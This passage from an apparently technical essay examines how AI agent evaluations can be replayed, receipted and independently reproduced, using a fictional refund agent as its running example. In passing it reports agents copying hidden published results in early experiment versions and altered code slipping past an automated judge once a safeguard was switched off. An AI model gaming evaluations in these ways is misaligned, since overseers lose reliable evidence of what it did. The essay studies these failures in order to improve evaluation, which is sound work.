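Nakajima's assessment also assumes that the outside environment matches the cut. If the shop cuts the log just before the refund, the remaining events contain no refund, but the customer still has the 30 dollars and the live refunds table still has the row. The shop itself has to restore an earlier copy of the table. Nakajima tested separately whether the outside world would look as if the discarded events had never happened, and 142,894 cuts failed. Most evaluators needn't worry about that number, because Nakajima treats every model call as irreversible simply because it costs money, but payments and emails are more serious.

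The archive comes from a single family of software, which Nakajima created. It includes 121 actual branches of a run, all of which began before any model request. They confirm that the software copies the earlier events correctly, but they don't test the harder case of continuing after a recorded reply. The verdicts also rely on the assumption that event types the program doesn't recognise have no outside effects.

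### What an untried plan is worth

Arguably, a replay plan is worthless until somebody executes it. The AppWorld archive and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots would both have done well on most checklists, yet neither reliably reproduced the original runs. A checklist covers only what its writer thought of, and it usually checks whether a field is filled in, not whether the value is true.

This is a good reason to give a favourable verdict little weight. Solozobov follows the same principle. The record's separate list of altered replays stays empty until somebody executes one, and the program never describes a run as replayable. At most, it reports that the conditions are satisfied.

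An unfavourable verdict is more useful. Solozobov answers the objection by arguing that an executed replay isn't well defined if the evidence fails the conditions, and the probe reports this for each decision. The argument holds when the missing item is essential, such as the model's identity in a live rerun. It is less convincing when the program fails a record over a field that it can never rate as fully present, or when the evidence is in another file, as with Nakajima's logs. After a failed check, someone should look for the missing item before concluding that it doesn't exist.

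The better argument for checking is that it takes little effort and can be done early. Solozobov's program reads an existing record and calls no model, so the shop could use it on the day of the test, when the old model version is still available and the database is easy to copy. Many of the items missing from the census must have existed when the tests were run. For example, someone must have had the results of the individual InterCode CTF exercises to calculate the published total. Those results could have been saved in one small file at the time, but they may now be impossible to recover.

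Nobody yet knows how many failures early checks would prevent. Qin and Tong say their census can't answer this because it looks only at past releases. They propose a trial with new evaluations, comparing the usual way of releasing results with one that requires the evidence for each claim. The trial would measure how many replays people can complete, how long an audit takes and how often a decision changes.

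Until someone runs that trial, it would be sensible for the shop to use the checklist first and then replay at least one run before publishing. The checklist would catch the missing payment system without risking a second refund. The replay could reveal faults that appear only when the code runs, like the one with login tokens in AppWorld, while the shop still has the original system to help find the cause.

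## What a record of an executed replay must show

Suppose the shop follows that advice and replays the refund run. It restores the orders database, supplies the recorded model replies and runs the tools again with a test payment system. The refund goes through, and somebody writes "replayed, matched" in the release notes. The second company can't tell from that note which version of the agent ran, what the shop compared, or whether other attempts went differently.

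### A receipt for the refund run

The shop could hand over something like this instead. The details are fictional.

| Entry | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Original run | Refund run of 12 March 2026, verdict "pass" |
| Candidate | Agent code at a named commit, dated model version, hashes of the instructions and tool descriptions |
| Evaluator | Refunds-table check at a named commit, with its hash before and after the replay |
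| Replay boundary | The model's replies come from the record. The agent's code, both tools and the check run again. |
| Environment | Container image by digest, database copy from just before the run, clock set to 12 March |
| Who and when | A tester at the shop who did not build the agent, 3 June 2026 |
| Comparison rule, dated 1 June | The verdict, the new refund row and every tool call with its arguments must match. Row numbers and timestamps may differ. Three attempts must finish, and the tester may start at most five. |
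| Attempts | Four started, three finished |
| Result | Match in all three finished attempts. Unknown in the second attempt, when the test payment system went down. |
| Deviations | A test payment system and a test credential replaced the real ones. |

The record must identify the candidate and evaluator that the replay used, because they may differ from those in the freeze record. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software deployments, has an archive of 90 replays of reference solutions, three for each of 30 tasks. Each task's named checks came out the same all three times. But for 23 tasks, the task files in one replay have a different fingerprint from those in the other two, so only 67 replays clearly used the same version of a task as another replay. The archive also lacks full identities for the submitted solutions and the shared grading code. The team later replayed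 one task's reference solution three more times, and the hashes of the task, grader and solution matched before and after the runs. For that task, a reader can tell exactly what the team tested.

The comparison rule needs a date because someone who has already seen the result can loosen the rule until it fits. Liu and Lu's AppWorld replays gave 42 matches or 70, depending on the rule. Outsiders must also be able to understand the rule. In an informal test, Zhu and Chang asked a language model to apply their frozen specification to 11 faults, and the model agreed with their checking program on three. They took this as a sign that the specification was ambiguous, though the model may have misread it.

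Listing every attempt guards against selective retries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that developers reran only 3.2 percent of automated software builds, but 67.73 percent of the rerun builds changed outcome. A team that reran only its failures and reported only the last attempt could turn many fails into passes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want a certificate for restored snapshots to state the number of attempted restorations, including any that aborted. It also helps to say what the count covers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's 144 successful checks covered 108 distinct states because some of the chosen starting points coincided. Similarly, Nakajima accounts for the Synthetic Players runs that the archive's own program did not verify: 586 completed runs outside the program's scope and 35 incomplete ones.

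The result needs a third value, "unknown", because an attempt can return a verdict without testing the candidate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives two examples, a test suite that times out on an overloaded machine and a check that runs on an old copy of the code. Recording these as failures would blame the candidate for a fault in the test. *EIO-Agents* (2026), which describes a record format for agent evaluations, keeps evaluator faults separate from agent failures. In its record for a healthcare agent, a jury produced 77 decisions with invalid evidence, 70 of which cited only a quotation that appears in no source.

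A reader can use the deviations to decide how far the replay bears on the original run. Zhong and colleagues apply the same admission checks to live and replayed results, so a replayed result must also pass them to count as evidence.

### What "it matched" refers to

Nakajima's seven meanings of replay give different answers for the sample receipt.

| Meaning | What it would require at the shop | Does the sample receipt support it? |
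|---|---|---|
| Byte | The new files are identical to the old ones. | No, since timestamps may differ |
| Trace | The log keeps the same events in the same order. | Not compared in full |
| Projection | Rebuilding the shop's state from the logged events gives the same refund total. | Not compared |
| Path | The agent goes through the same sequence of model calls, tool calls and actions. | Yes for the tool calls |
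| Decision | The agent grants the refund again. | Yes |
| Execution | The agent's code can run again on recorded results, with no live calls. | Not tested, because the tools ran live |
| Environment | The outside world is as the record implies, so the customer has the 30 dollars. | No, because the payment system was a test version |

A match in one row doesn't guarantee a match in the others. The shop could have perfect copies of its old files and still lack a stored response that the agent's code needs to run.

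Some of the matches in the sample receipt are partly due to the replay reusing the model's recorded replies, which specify the tools and their arguments. The matching path is therefore evidence only about the code that turns those replies into calls.

A byte match can also establish only a narrow point. Software can regenerate the healthcare record in *EIO-Agents* byte for byte, and its hash matches. But 30 of the record's 34 findings come from the jury, and the match shows only that the file preserves the jury's opinions, not whether they are right. *EIO-Agents* marks none of those 30 findings as proven.

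### Replays that start in different places

In BTS-AgentBench, the building-sensor benchmark, "the replay matched" could refer to any of three operations, which Kim and Lee call selection replay, artifact replay and trajectory rescoring.

Selection replay chooses the benchmark's tasks again from the sensor logs and a frozen catalogue of sensors. A match shows that the rules still pick the same 532 tasks in the same order. The replay has to use the catalogue because some sensors could belong to several entries, and the catalogue fixes which one to use. If one of those choices was wrong, every replay would repeat the error.

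Artifact replay takes the chosen tasks as given and recomputes their reference answers from the sensor data. Trajectory rescoring scores a model's saved messages and tool results again. It is the only one of the three that concerns a model's performance.

Keeping the operations separate also helps locate a fault. If artifact replay produces a different reference answer, something has changed in how the benchmark builds its tasks. If a saved conversation gets a different score while the reference answers stay the same, the evaluator is the more likely cause. Kim and Lee also state limits on their checks. For example, matching checksums for the input files don't show that the building's owners collected the data correctly.

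In ClaimReceipt, Zhu and Chang's replay starts from the seller's script for some records and from the recorded offer for 792 others. In 210 of those 792, the seller used a fixed menu, so the replay could recompute the offer too. A single total would hide these differences, so a receipt that covers several starting points needs a separate count for each.

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish bundle replay, which rechecks saved files without running the agent, from an execution rerun, which runs the agent again. Bundle replay took 1.31 milliseconds per run, while the rerun took 16.88 seconds. In their tests with live models, a replay counts as successful only if both the bundle replay and the rerun succeed.

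### Forty-four records stored in three ways

A replay can also fail because nobody can find the right files. *Reliable Before Profitable* tested this with the 44 records mentioned earlier from QuantHarness, its trading-strategy system. Each record follows one strategy from the original request, through testing and approval by an automated judge, to the final step, when the system freezes the approved code.

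The researchers had altered the code in 28 of the records after the judge approved it. The system blocked the altered code in 14 of these and, with a safeguard switched off, froze it in the other 14. The code in the remaining 16 records was unchanged.

A replay counted as verified only if the approved code gave the same validation outcome as in the record and completed its trading simulation with the same status, and the final step reached the same decision about the same version of the code. The simulated profits did not have to match. A verified replay of any of the 14 records in which altered code got through therefore reproduced the mistake. The judge did not run again, because its saved recommendation was one of the replay's inputs.

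A language model searched each record for the files that the replay needed. The replay succeeded for all 44 records when the files had descriptive names, links and an index of their roles, but for none when the same files had only numbers for names. With the numbered files, the model still found 43.2 percent of the audit evidence, and in six records it found enough to reconstruct the final step, but it never found all ten inputs for rerunning the tests. A third version, which kept only the final files, also gave no verified replays.

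The result for the numbered files is not as bad as it sounds, because the model had to find more than 20 items with at most 12 tool calls, and only the organised version let it look up several in one call. A patient person might have managed with the numbered files, but not with the third version, which left out the intermediate files. The shop can avoid both problems by keeping those files and listing each file's role, location and hash in its receipt.

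### Re-executing the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and builds on some of them. Its developers released an archive of 245 versions and 6,006 evaluations, each covering one version's attempt at one of 200 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (October 2026), Ding, Tong and colleagues tested whether the archive's main rankings would hold in a replay.

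The archive covers the full system and two reduced variants. The best version of the full system passed 100 of 200 tasks, and the runner-up passed 87. The best version without self-improvement passed 23 of 59, and the best without open-ended exploration passed 14 of 60. Ding and colleagues asked whether the same version would still come first and whether the full system and the two reduced variants would keep their order.

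Their replay applies the agent's archived patch to the project's code and runs the tests, so no model takes part. The team selected 1,929 evaluations from 15 versions, including the leading versions of each variant. It ran each evaluation three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor, to see whether a slow machine would change the verdict. All 11,574 runs finished. Before the first run, the team had fixed the evaluations, the code and the decision rule, and had predicted that the rankings would hold.

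Before grading, the original system removed any edits to test files and to one configuration file from the patches. Replaying the stored patches unfiltered would have tested changes that the original evaluation had excluded, so Ding and colleagues rebuilt the filter. Its output matched the archived graded patches in size and checksum for all 6,006 evaluations.

They also regraded the archived test logs and got the recorded verdict in 5,999 of 6,006 cases. All seven exceptions were for one Astropy task whose list of required tests had changed. Regrading alone would not have revealed the problem with the patches, because it uses only the logs and doesn't involve applying a patch.

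Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts across their three runs at normal speed. Those two, both for the same task in the Sphinx project, were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed on the slow setting. Another 23 evaluations contradicted the archive in all six runs.

| Evaluations | Tasks | Archive | Replay | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | One in Astropy | Fail | Pass | The revised list drops a required test that the original runs had not reported as passing. |
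| 9 | Two in Sphinx | Pass | Fail | Required tests fetch a web address, and the replay had no network access. |
| 7 | One in Django | Fail | Pass | Unknown |

A receipt should record the changed list and the missing network as deviations, so that a reader can see that 16 of the 23 differences don't show any change in the patches.

The Django evaluations show that six identical results are not a good reason to trust the replay over the archive. When a co-author repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine, the seven Django evaluations failed in all 42 of their runs, with database errors like those in the archive. The recorded code commits, patch hashes and exit codes were the same on both machines, so those records did not capture whatever caused the difference. Ding and colleagues can't say which verdict is correct.

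The two machines agreed on 99.49 percent of individual runs, and their majority verdicts at normal speed differed for only 10 evaluations. The second replay still failed, because the team had decided before reading the second machine's verdicts that all 23 differences from the archive had to recur, and not all of them did.

The team then ran the evaluations three times each with newly rebuilt container images, which hold the software each task needs. The majority verdict changed for 16 of the 1,929 evaluations, or 0.83 percent. Eight of the 16 were Astropy evaluations that failed every time with the old images and passed every time with the new ones. The two sets of images contain different versions of the test program pytest, but the comparison doesn't establish that this was the cause. A receipt should give the image's digest because the same label can later refer to a different image.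 In August 2026, the maintainers replaced all 200 images under the label "latest".

The record must keep "unknown" separate from "fail". A newer version of the grader returned "not found" for all 6,006 archived logs because they lacked the markers it requires around the test output. Counting those results as fails would have turned every archived pass into a fail. After the team added the markers, every verdict matched the old grader's, although 709 logs still had no usable test results and counted as fails under both versions.

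### Why the rankings held

The same version came first in all these comparisons, and the three variants kept their order. The ranking depends on totals, and each changed verdict moves a total by only one task. To draw level, the runner-up would have needed at least 13 verdicts to change in its favour.

The gap between the variants was smaller. With only seven more passes, the best version without self-improvement would have had 30 out of 59, just over half, and overtaken the full system. The replay's results differed from the archived ones 23 times, so the size of the gap doesn't fully explain why the order held. The order also held because none of the changes affected the variant without self-improvement, while 22 of the 23 affected versions of the full system. For both the best version and the runner-up, the gains and losses cancelled out.

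Changes in a test tend to affect several versions at once, which is why the 23 differences come from only four tasks. If two versions attempted the same tasks, a broken test may lower both scores without changing their order. The variants' order is less protected because they attempted different numbers of tasks. Changing one verdict moves a score out of 59 by 1.7 percentage points and a score out of 200 by half a point.

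At the observed disagreement rate of 1.19 percent, a version tested on 200 tasks would have two or three changed verdicts. That could reverse a lead of one or two tasks, but not a lead of 13. Ding and colleagues knew the margins before they began, and they note that their test doesn't address close decisions.

The replay also does not rerun the original search. The Darwin Gödel Machine used test verdicts to compare and promote versions during the search, so a different early verdict might have led it to build on a different version and produce different descendants. The team could not test those choices. According to the released code, a version had to pass four of its first ten tasks before attempting more, but 38 of the 89 retained versions had passed fewer, so the archive is inconsistent with the code's search procedure. An unchanged ranking also does not show whether the tests accept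 the right patches, which the paper examines in a separate experiment on dependency caches.

### What hashes and signatures add

A hash works best when it covers several parts of the record together. If each part is hashed separately, an insider could attach a genuine replay of an old agent to the verdict for a new one, and each part would still pass its own check.

Hu and colleagues tested for such swaps in records that link an agent's claims to its sources and its run. When they moved a claim from one record to another, separate records of the citation and the run detected the swap 18 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a single hash covering the claim, source and run. Across all kinds of swap, the single hash detected 1,275 of 1,280.

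The method cannot determine whether a source supports a claim. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues damaged the records in nine ways. Their program rejected all 144 damaged records, but it accepted all 16 records in which the claim only shared words with a source that did not support it.

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key approved the contents. *CATP* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, signs a receipt for each permission decision. It fills in the policy details from a record made at the time of the decision, because the policy file may have changed since. The shop should do the same with its settings. But *CATP* acknowledges that a receipt cannot "independently prove the host's execution order or honesty".

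Nakajima's public example has a similar limit. Its checking program verifies the signature on a statement about the environment in which a replay continues, but does not inspect the environment. If the shop signs a statement that it restored the database from 12 March, the signature shows who made the statement, but the database may still be the wrong one.

Signatures also don't reveal a missing receipt. Before a trial of 30 simulated sales, Zhu and Chang signed a list of everything they planned to run. They later removed the last receipt, and the other 29 still formed a valid chain. Their program detected the gap only because it had the list, and it returned "inconclusive". The shop could publish a similar list of planned replays, which would make it harder to run ten and report only the best. The overhead in the trial was small, at 9.9 kilobytes per sale and 0.021 percent of the model's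 running time.

But one operator held all the keys in that trial, and nothing would reveal a sale that the operator had kept out of the system. Similarly, the shop controls the machine, the recorder and the signing key behind its own receipt, so it could run one agent and record the hashes of another. Hu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes a trustworthy runner and logger.

Special hardware can reduce this dependence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the test code and the data into a protected area of a computer, which runs the test and produces cryptographic evidence of what it ran. The results go into a public registry. Users would then rely on the hardware and its maker instead of the evaluator's word. This method would be harder to apply to the refund agent if its model or payment system ran outside the protected area, because the evidence would cover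 only what ran inside.

It would be simpler for the second company to run the replay itself from the shop's files. It would then no longer have to trust the shop's report of the result in June, but it would still depend on the shop's record of what the model and tools returned in March.

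## Independent reproduction and what makes it independent

To stop depending on the shop's files, the second company has to test the claim in its own way. How much it learns depends on which parts of the shop's evaluation it replaces, and the official terms only roughly describe which parts those are.

### Official definitions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines three terms. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result using the author's artefacts, such as code and data. Replicability means that an independent group can get the same result using artefacts it develops itself.

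ACM used to define "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. According to *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped the definitions to match usage in other fields but did not change existing badges. A "replicated" badge from early 2020 therefore means the same as a "reproduced" badge today.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility from replicability by whether the data are new. Results are reproducible if the same data, code and conditions of analysis give consistent results, and replicable if separate studies of the same question, each with its own data, agree. Under this definition, the original team can carry out a replication in its own laboratory, whereas ACM requires a different group.

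The two systems give these names to what the second company might do:

| What the company does | ACM before the swap | ACM now | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the run from the shop's files | Replicability | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Writes its own check but keeps the shop's orders | No clear term | No clear term | No clear term |
| Writes its own orders, harness and check | Reproducibility | Replicability | Replicability |

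The Academies also allow "reproducibility" to mean that the data and code are available, whether or not anybody has used them. The word can therefore describe both instructions for a replay that hasn't been run and the record of one that has.

In everyday use, people often treat "reproducibility" and "replicability" as synonyms, as the National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes. Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) found that some fields make no distinction between the words and others use them in opposite senses.

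In AI evaluations, it also isn't obvious what counts as the data. If the agent's answers are the data, a live rerun of the shop's own test collects new data, so it arguably counts as a replication under the Academies' definition, even though it keeps the shop's orders and evaluator. Saying which parts changed is more informative than calling the rerun a reproduction or a replication.

### What a second test can replace

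*EPOCH* distinguishes four levels of independence in a replay:

- Process independence means reconstructing the same candidate in a clean process.
- Implementation independence means rebuilding the target with another program.
- Representation independence means using a different mathematical form, for example doing the same calculation in two equivalent descriptions of a finite field.
- Formal reflection means moving selected checks into a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

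Each level confirms only a particular statement. One of *EPOCH*'s results is a quantum circuit for part of the AES encryption standard that uses 9,234 resource-intensive "T gates" instead of 10,746. Testing all 256 possible inputs shows that the circuit computes the right function, but not that no smaller circuit exists. In another example, a proof in the language Lean shows that a conclusion about a determinant follows from an assumption about a polynomial, but somebody still has to establish the assumption.

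*EPOCH* mostly deals with fixed mathematical objects, so its levels don't include a new machine, a new person or new data. All three matter for an agent, so this table adds them. It leaves out formal reflection, which has no obvious counterpart in the refund test.

| What is new | Example | A fault this could reveal | A fault that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The shop restarts the check before using it again. | Old data left in memory | A missing package on every other machine |
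| Host | The check runs on the company's computer. | A dependence on the shop's network | A step that only the shop's staff know |
| Operator | A company employee follows the instructions. | An unwritten step | A coding slip in the check |
| Implementation | The company writes its own check of the refunds table. | The coding slip | A table row with no payment behind it |
| Representation | The company reads the payment processor's ledger. | The missing payment | Test orders that are too easy |
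| Data | The company invents new orders and complaints. | An agent that copes only with the shop's orders | A faulty check, if the company kept the shop's |

Each row is separate from the others, so a company could invent hundreds of new orders and still mark them with the shop's faulty check. A new part also isn't necessarily better than the old one. *EPOCH* tests its checkers by corrupting a coefficient or a circuit gate and requiring the checker to reject the result. The company could test its new check the same way, by giving it a refund for the wrong amount.

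### Writing the program again from its description

A score measures a particular program, and the idea behind the program may deserve less credit than a good score suggests. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *The Implementation Lottery*, which studied AI agents that try to improve a standard machine-learning program for classifying the rows of a table.

Each idea was written on a card that listed what the program had to do and which choices were open. One idea was to stop training early, and another was to filter the input features. Once the cards were frozen, a language model wrote separate programs from each card. The study covered 3,048 of these assignments on 31 tasks in three rounds.

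The comparison of old and new code comes from the last round, which covered 18 tasks. For each task, the researchers scored five programs per card on development data, chose the card with the best average and kept its highest-scoring program. They also had the model write 12 fresh programs from each card. They then ran the same final test on the selected program and the fresh ones, using data not used in the selection.

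The researchers did this under two arrangements. In the "bounded" one, the model had at most four calls to write each program. In the "agentic" one, it could read and edit files in a freer session. The figures below are in percentage points of accuracy, adjusted for programs that crashed or departed from the card.

| | Bounded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program's gain over the baseline | 0.48 | 0.80 |
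| Fresh programs' average gain | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference, with 95 percent interval | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |
| Difference on the median task | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Smallest average difference after removing one task | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Most of the selected programs' gain did not carry over to new code. But the average depends heavily on a few tasks, and the difference on a typical task was close to zero. Some of the gap may come from fresh programs that crashed, since these count against the average. When Ning and colleagues kept only programs that a model judged faithful to the card, the agentic difference was 0.33, with an interval from −0.05 to 1.00. Removing a single task reduced the difference to 0.01.

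The comparison was planned in advance but was secondary. None of the four main tests gave clear evidence that scoring several programs per idea, or averaging their scores, leads to a better choice of idea.

Someone who only wants the best accuracy should keep the selected program. Programs that beat their card's average in development also tended to beat it in the final test, so the selected program's advantage was partly real. Someone who wants to use the idea in another system needs to know how fresh programs perform. The second company is like the person keeping the selected program if it buys the shop's agent, and like the person reusing the idea if it builds its own agent from a description.

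The study also shows that an exact rerun is weak evidence of a program's quality. Ning and colleagues reran eight programs that used one type of classifier and reproduced every saved prediction. In seven of the eight, the fitting procedure had hit a limit of 300 steps before it converged, and the reruns matched because they stopped too early in the same way.

### Reproducing published results without the code

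The cards were written for people or models to implement, but a published paper's methods section often leaves out details. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce social-science results without the authors' code.

One study tested agents on 48 papers in economics and political science. People had already confirmed that each paper's original code produced the published results. A language model extracted a description of the methods and blanked out the numbers in the results tables. The agents received this description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write the analysis themselves.

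Keeping the answers hidden was necessary because agents in early versions of the experiment often copied the published results when they could see them. In the final version, Kohler and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden files and checked that the agents had calculated their numbers from the data.

Across seven combinations of model and agent software, the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the originals 78 to 91 percent of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have matched the sign 68 percent of the time. For the best combination, GPT-5.4 with the OpenCode software, more than 80 percent of coefficients also fell within the original 95 percent confidence interval. These figures exclude coefficients the agents failed to produce. The best combination produced 81 percent of all the coefficients in the papers, so it matched the original sign for about three quarters of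 the full set.

When a table didn't match, another agent compared the old and new code to find the cause. The most common cause was that the paper had left out or misdescribed something in the code. In one paper, the data used numbers for political parties, but the text didn't say which number meant Democrats. One agent guessed 100, and the other correctly guessed 200. Mistakes by the agents were the second most common cause. A language model assigned these causes, so their exact shares are uncertain.

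Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to guess at missing details. If they guess correctly, the numbers match and nobody learns that the description was incomplete. Benureau and Rougier's *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) gives a smaller example, a description of a random walk that seems precise but omits the starting value and the random-number generator.

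Kohler and colleagues' study doesn't fit neatly under either official definition. They call it reproduction because it uses the same data, but the Academies' definition also requires the same code. ACM's "replicability" requires new artefacts, which include data.

### When separate attempts make the same mistake

Two people can work separately and still fail in the same cases. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without working together. The researchers ran every program on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

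If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, they should fail together on about one input in a million. If both fail on the same difficult inputs, they fail together on one in 1,000, and the second program adds no protection. This can happen even when the people who wrote the programs have never met, because they may find the same case confusing or misread the same sentence.

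Two reproductions by the same language model also share its training data and, if the version is the same, its weights. In the last two rounds of Ning and colleagues' study, one DeepSeek model wrote all the programs. The 12 fresh programs for each card came from separate sessions, so they show how much that model's code varies, but a tendency in the model's code could affect all 12.

Suppose the second company asks two copies of one model to write checks for the refund agent, and both take "refund the damaged item" to include the delivery charge. The checks will agree with each other, but both will reject a correct refund. A model from another developer might interpret the sentence differently, and the disagreement would prompt someone to reread the specification. Kohler and colleagues give three examples of underspecified papers, and Claude and GPT-5.4 made different choices in each.

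Using another developer's model doesn't guarantee independence, since developers train on much of the same public text. When Kohler and colleagues repeated some of their reproductions with the same agents, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs. Repeating a reproduction with one model is therefore useful for measuring random variation, but it can't rule out a misreading that the runs share. Neither study measured how often different model families make the same mistake, so it is hard to say how much weight to give agreement between two families.

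*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) uses "independent reproduction" for something much closer to repetition. In the paper's system, language models write evaluators for file-handling tasks, use them to improve an agent and then correct the evaluators. The paper reports, as independent reproduction, that three separate searches produced the same corrected evaluator for one task, byte for byte. It also reports that separate runs reached identical final files.

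The searches produced byte-identical corrections, which shows that the system is stable. But they used the same model family and method, so they could easily share a mistake. The match might even suggest that the searches had little independence, although the correction only replaced a lenient text comparison with an exact one, and there may be few ways to write that.

Another of their tasks shows how an evaluator and its tests can share a blind spot. The agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in every empty folder. The first evaluator checked only five of the eight empty folders. Claude had written both the evaluator and its test cases, and the test for missing placeholders removed all of them at once, so the evaluator passed despite checking only five folders.

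Li and colleagues have better evidence from outside the system. MCPMark, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, has its own checking programs, written by experts. The generated evaluators agreed with these on all 141 test cases made by Claude, but on only 113 of 122 different results that agents later produced. In three of the nine disagreements, the generated evaluator had accepted a wrong result, and all three results came from GLM-5.2, a model from another developer.

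GLM-5.2 may have exposed what Claude had missed because it was a weaker agent and produced more wrong results (66, compared with Claude's nine), rather than because it came from a different model family. If the evaluators had the same error rate on both agents' results, they would probably have accepted none of Claude's nine.

### Drummond's argument against exact reruns

Some researchers have doubted that rerunning the same code is worthwhile. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, objected to proposals that machine-learning researchers should submit all their code and data with their papers. He called an exact rerun "replicability" and a different experiment with the same result "reproducibility". ACM currently uses the two terms the other way around.

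His main example is the speed of light. In the 1670s, the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, such as irregularities in Io's orbit. Astronomers accepted Rømer's conclusion more than fifty years later, after James Bradley found a quite different kind of evidence in the apparent movement of stars.

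Watching Io again with the same telescope would have given the same times and would not have ruled out the other explanations. Drummond concludes that a second experiment carries more weight the more it differs from the first. An exact rerun carries the least weight and is useful mainly for catching fraud, which he thought too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers.

The replies mostly accept that a different experiment is stronger evidence, but dispute that an exact rerun is worthless. *The Recomputation Manifesto* (2013) gives the example of cold fusion, where an exact repetition of the original experiments would have been very welcome. *Reproducible Pattern Recognition Research* (2016) concedes that shared code doesn't show a result to be correct, but argues that it makes mistakes easier to find. It cites an economic study that supporters of austerity used around the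 world before other researchers found its errors, which access to the analysis would probably have revealed sooner. ACM took a middle position in version 1.0 of *Artifact Review and Badging*, which calls a rerun with the authors' artefacts a weak form of checking but "an important first step".

Benureau and Rougier add that writing new code protects against an error in the old code, because a second programmer may not repeat it. But if the new code gives a different answer, the programmer needs the original to find out why. Finding the cause is harder with the very different experiments Drummond prefers, since any of the differences could explain a failure to get the same result.

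He is right about what a successful rerun proves, but his argument is weaker as a reason not to keep the materials, particularly for AI agents. Reruns can catch more than fraud: 29 of Liu and Lu's 71 AppWorld replays did not match under the strictest rule, mostly because of login-token expiry times. A team also no longer has to choose between a rerun and a fresh implementation, since reimplementing a paper's analysis cost Kohler and colleagues between about one and eight dollars in model use.

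### What a failed reproduction can mean

Suppose the second company tests the agent on ten new orders with its own check, and the agent fails four. The shop's claim might be false, but the company's check might also be wrong, its orders might include cases that the claim never covered, or the agent might succeed only some of the time.

The company can narrow this down by swapping one part at a time. First, it can run its own check on the shop's saved refunds table. If that check fails a run that the shop's check passed, the two programs give different results on the same evidence, and someone can compare them line by line. Next, the company can run the shop's check on the ten new runs. If that check also fails the same four, the cause is more likely to be the orders or the agent. Finally, it can repeat the shop's original order live several times. If the agent passes only seven times out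 of ten, it was less reliable than its one recorded pass made it seem.

A result can also shrink without anyone making a mistake. Ning and colleagues compared the selected programs' gains on the development data with the average gains of fresh programs in the final test. The gains fell by 0.61 points in the bounded arrangement and 1.12 in the agentic one. Part of the fall came from choosing the program with the highest score, because a high score is partly luck, and part came from switching to new data and new code. If a team published only the development score, a reproduction would fall short of it even if the team's code was correct.

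The people or agents attempting the reproduction may also cause the failure. Kohler and colleagues found that many of the largest differences came from mismatched units, such as an original table in dollars and data in cents. Because they already knew that the original code worked, they could look for the cause in the description, the data or the agent. The second company could narrow its search in the same way by replaying the shop's run before starting its own test.

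Safety researchers often want to know whether an old finding still holds for the latest models. Running the old code on a new model tests whether the finding extends to that model, which is closer to what the National Academies call generalisability. It is neither a replay of the original run nor a reproduction of the original claim, because the model being evaluated has changed. If the new model behaves differently, the original finding may still be true of the old one.

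The new model's training data may also include the original paper. If the model recognises the scenario, it may behave differently than it would in an unfamiliar one, and the researchers can't easily distinguish this from a real change in its tendencies. To check, they can write new scenarios with the same structure and run the model on both the original and new versions. Repeating the original experiment on the original model first also helps confirm that the code still works, but this is possible only while the developer keeps that model available.

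## Why a replay tests the execution path and not the specification

The second company compares the refund run with the customer's complaint and finds a mistake. The order contained a lamp and a kettle, which cost 30 dollars each. The lamp arrived damaged, but the agent refunded the kettle.

The customer received the right amount and may never complain. But the shop's records now show a refund for a working kettle, so the system may refuse to refund the kettle if it breaks later. On an order with differently priced items, the same mistake would refund the wrong amount.

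The shop's check passes if the order has one new 30-dollar row, and refunding the kettle created one. Rescoring the saved table therefore gives a pass. So does rerunning the tools with the model's recorded replies, which repeats the refund call with the kettle's item number. A live rerun would pass no matter which of the two items the agent chose. Even the payment processor's ledger, which the company might treat as an independent check, shows only that 30 dollars went to the right customer.

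A matching replay establishes that the evaluator gives the replay the same verdict as the recorded run. It doesn't establish that either run met the specification, which is met only if the agent refunded the damaged item. In this case, the evaluator passed the recorded run even though it didn't meet the specification. A more exact replay is more like the recorded run, so it repeats the mistake more exactly.

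The same gap appears when researchers turn written claims into tests. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, a program that checks a paper's claims against its own data, and notes that "replay checks only the step from evidence to verdict". In one case, ARATest wrongly reported an inconsistency in a table because the software that converted the paper had swapped two column headings. The published claim was sound. Recomputing the verdict from the converted table would have produced the same false inconsistency every time.

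### What a match does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent meets the specification after a test has come out well:

P(S | match) = P(match | S) P(S) / [P(match | S) P(S) + P(match | not S) P(not S)].

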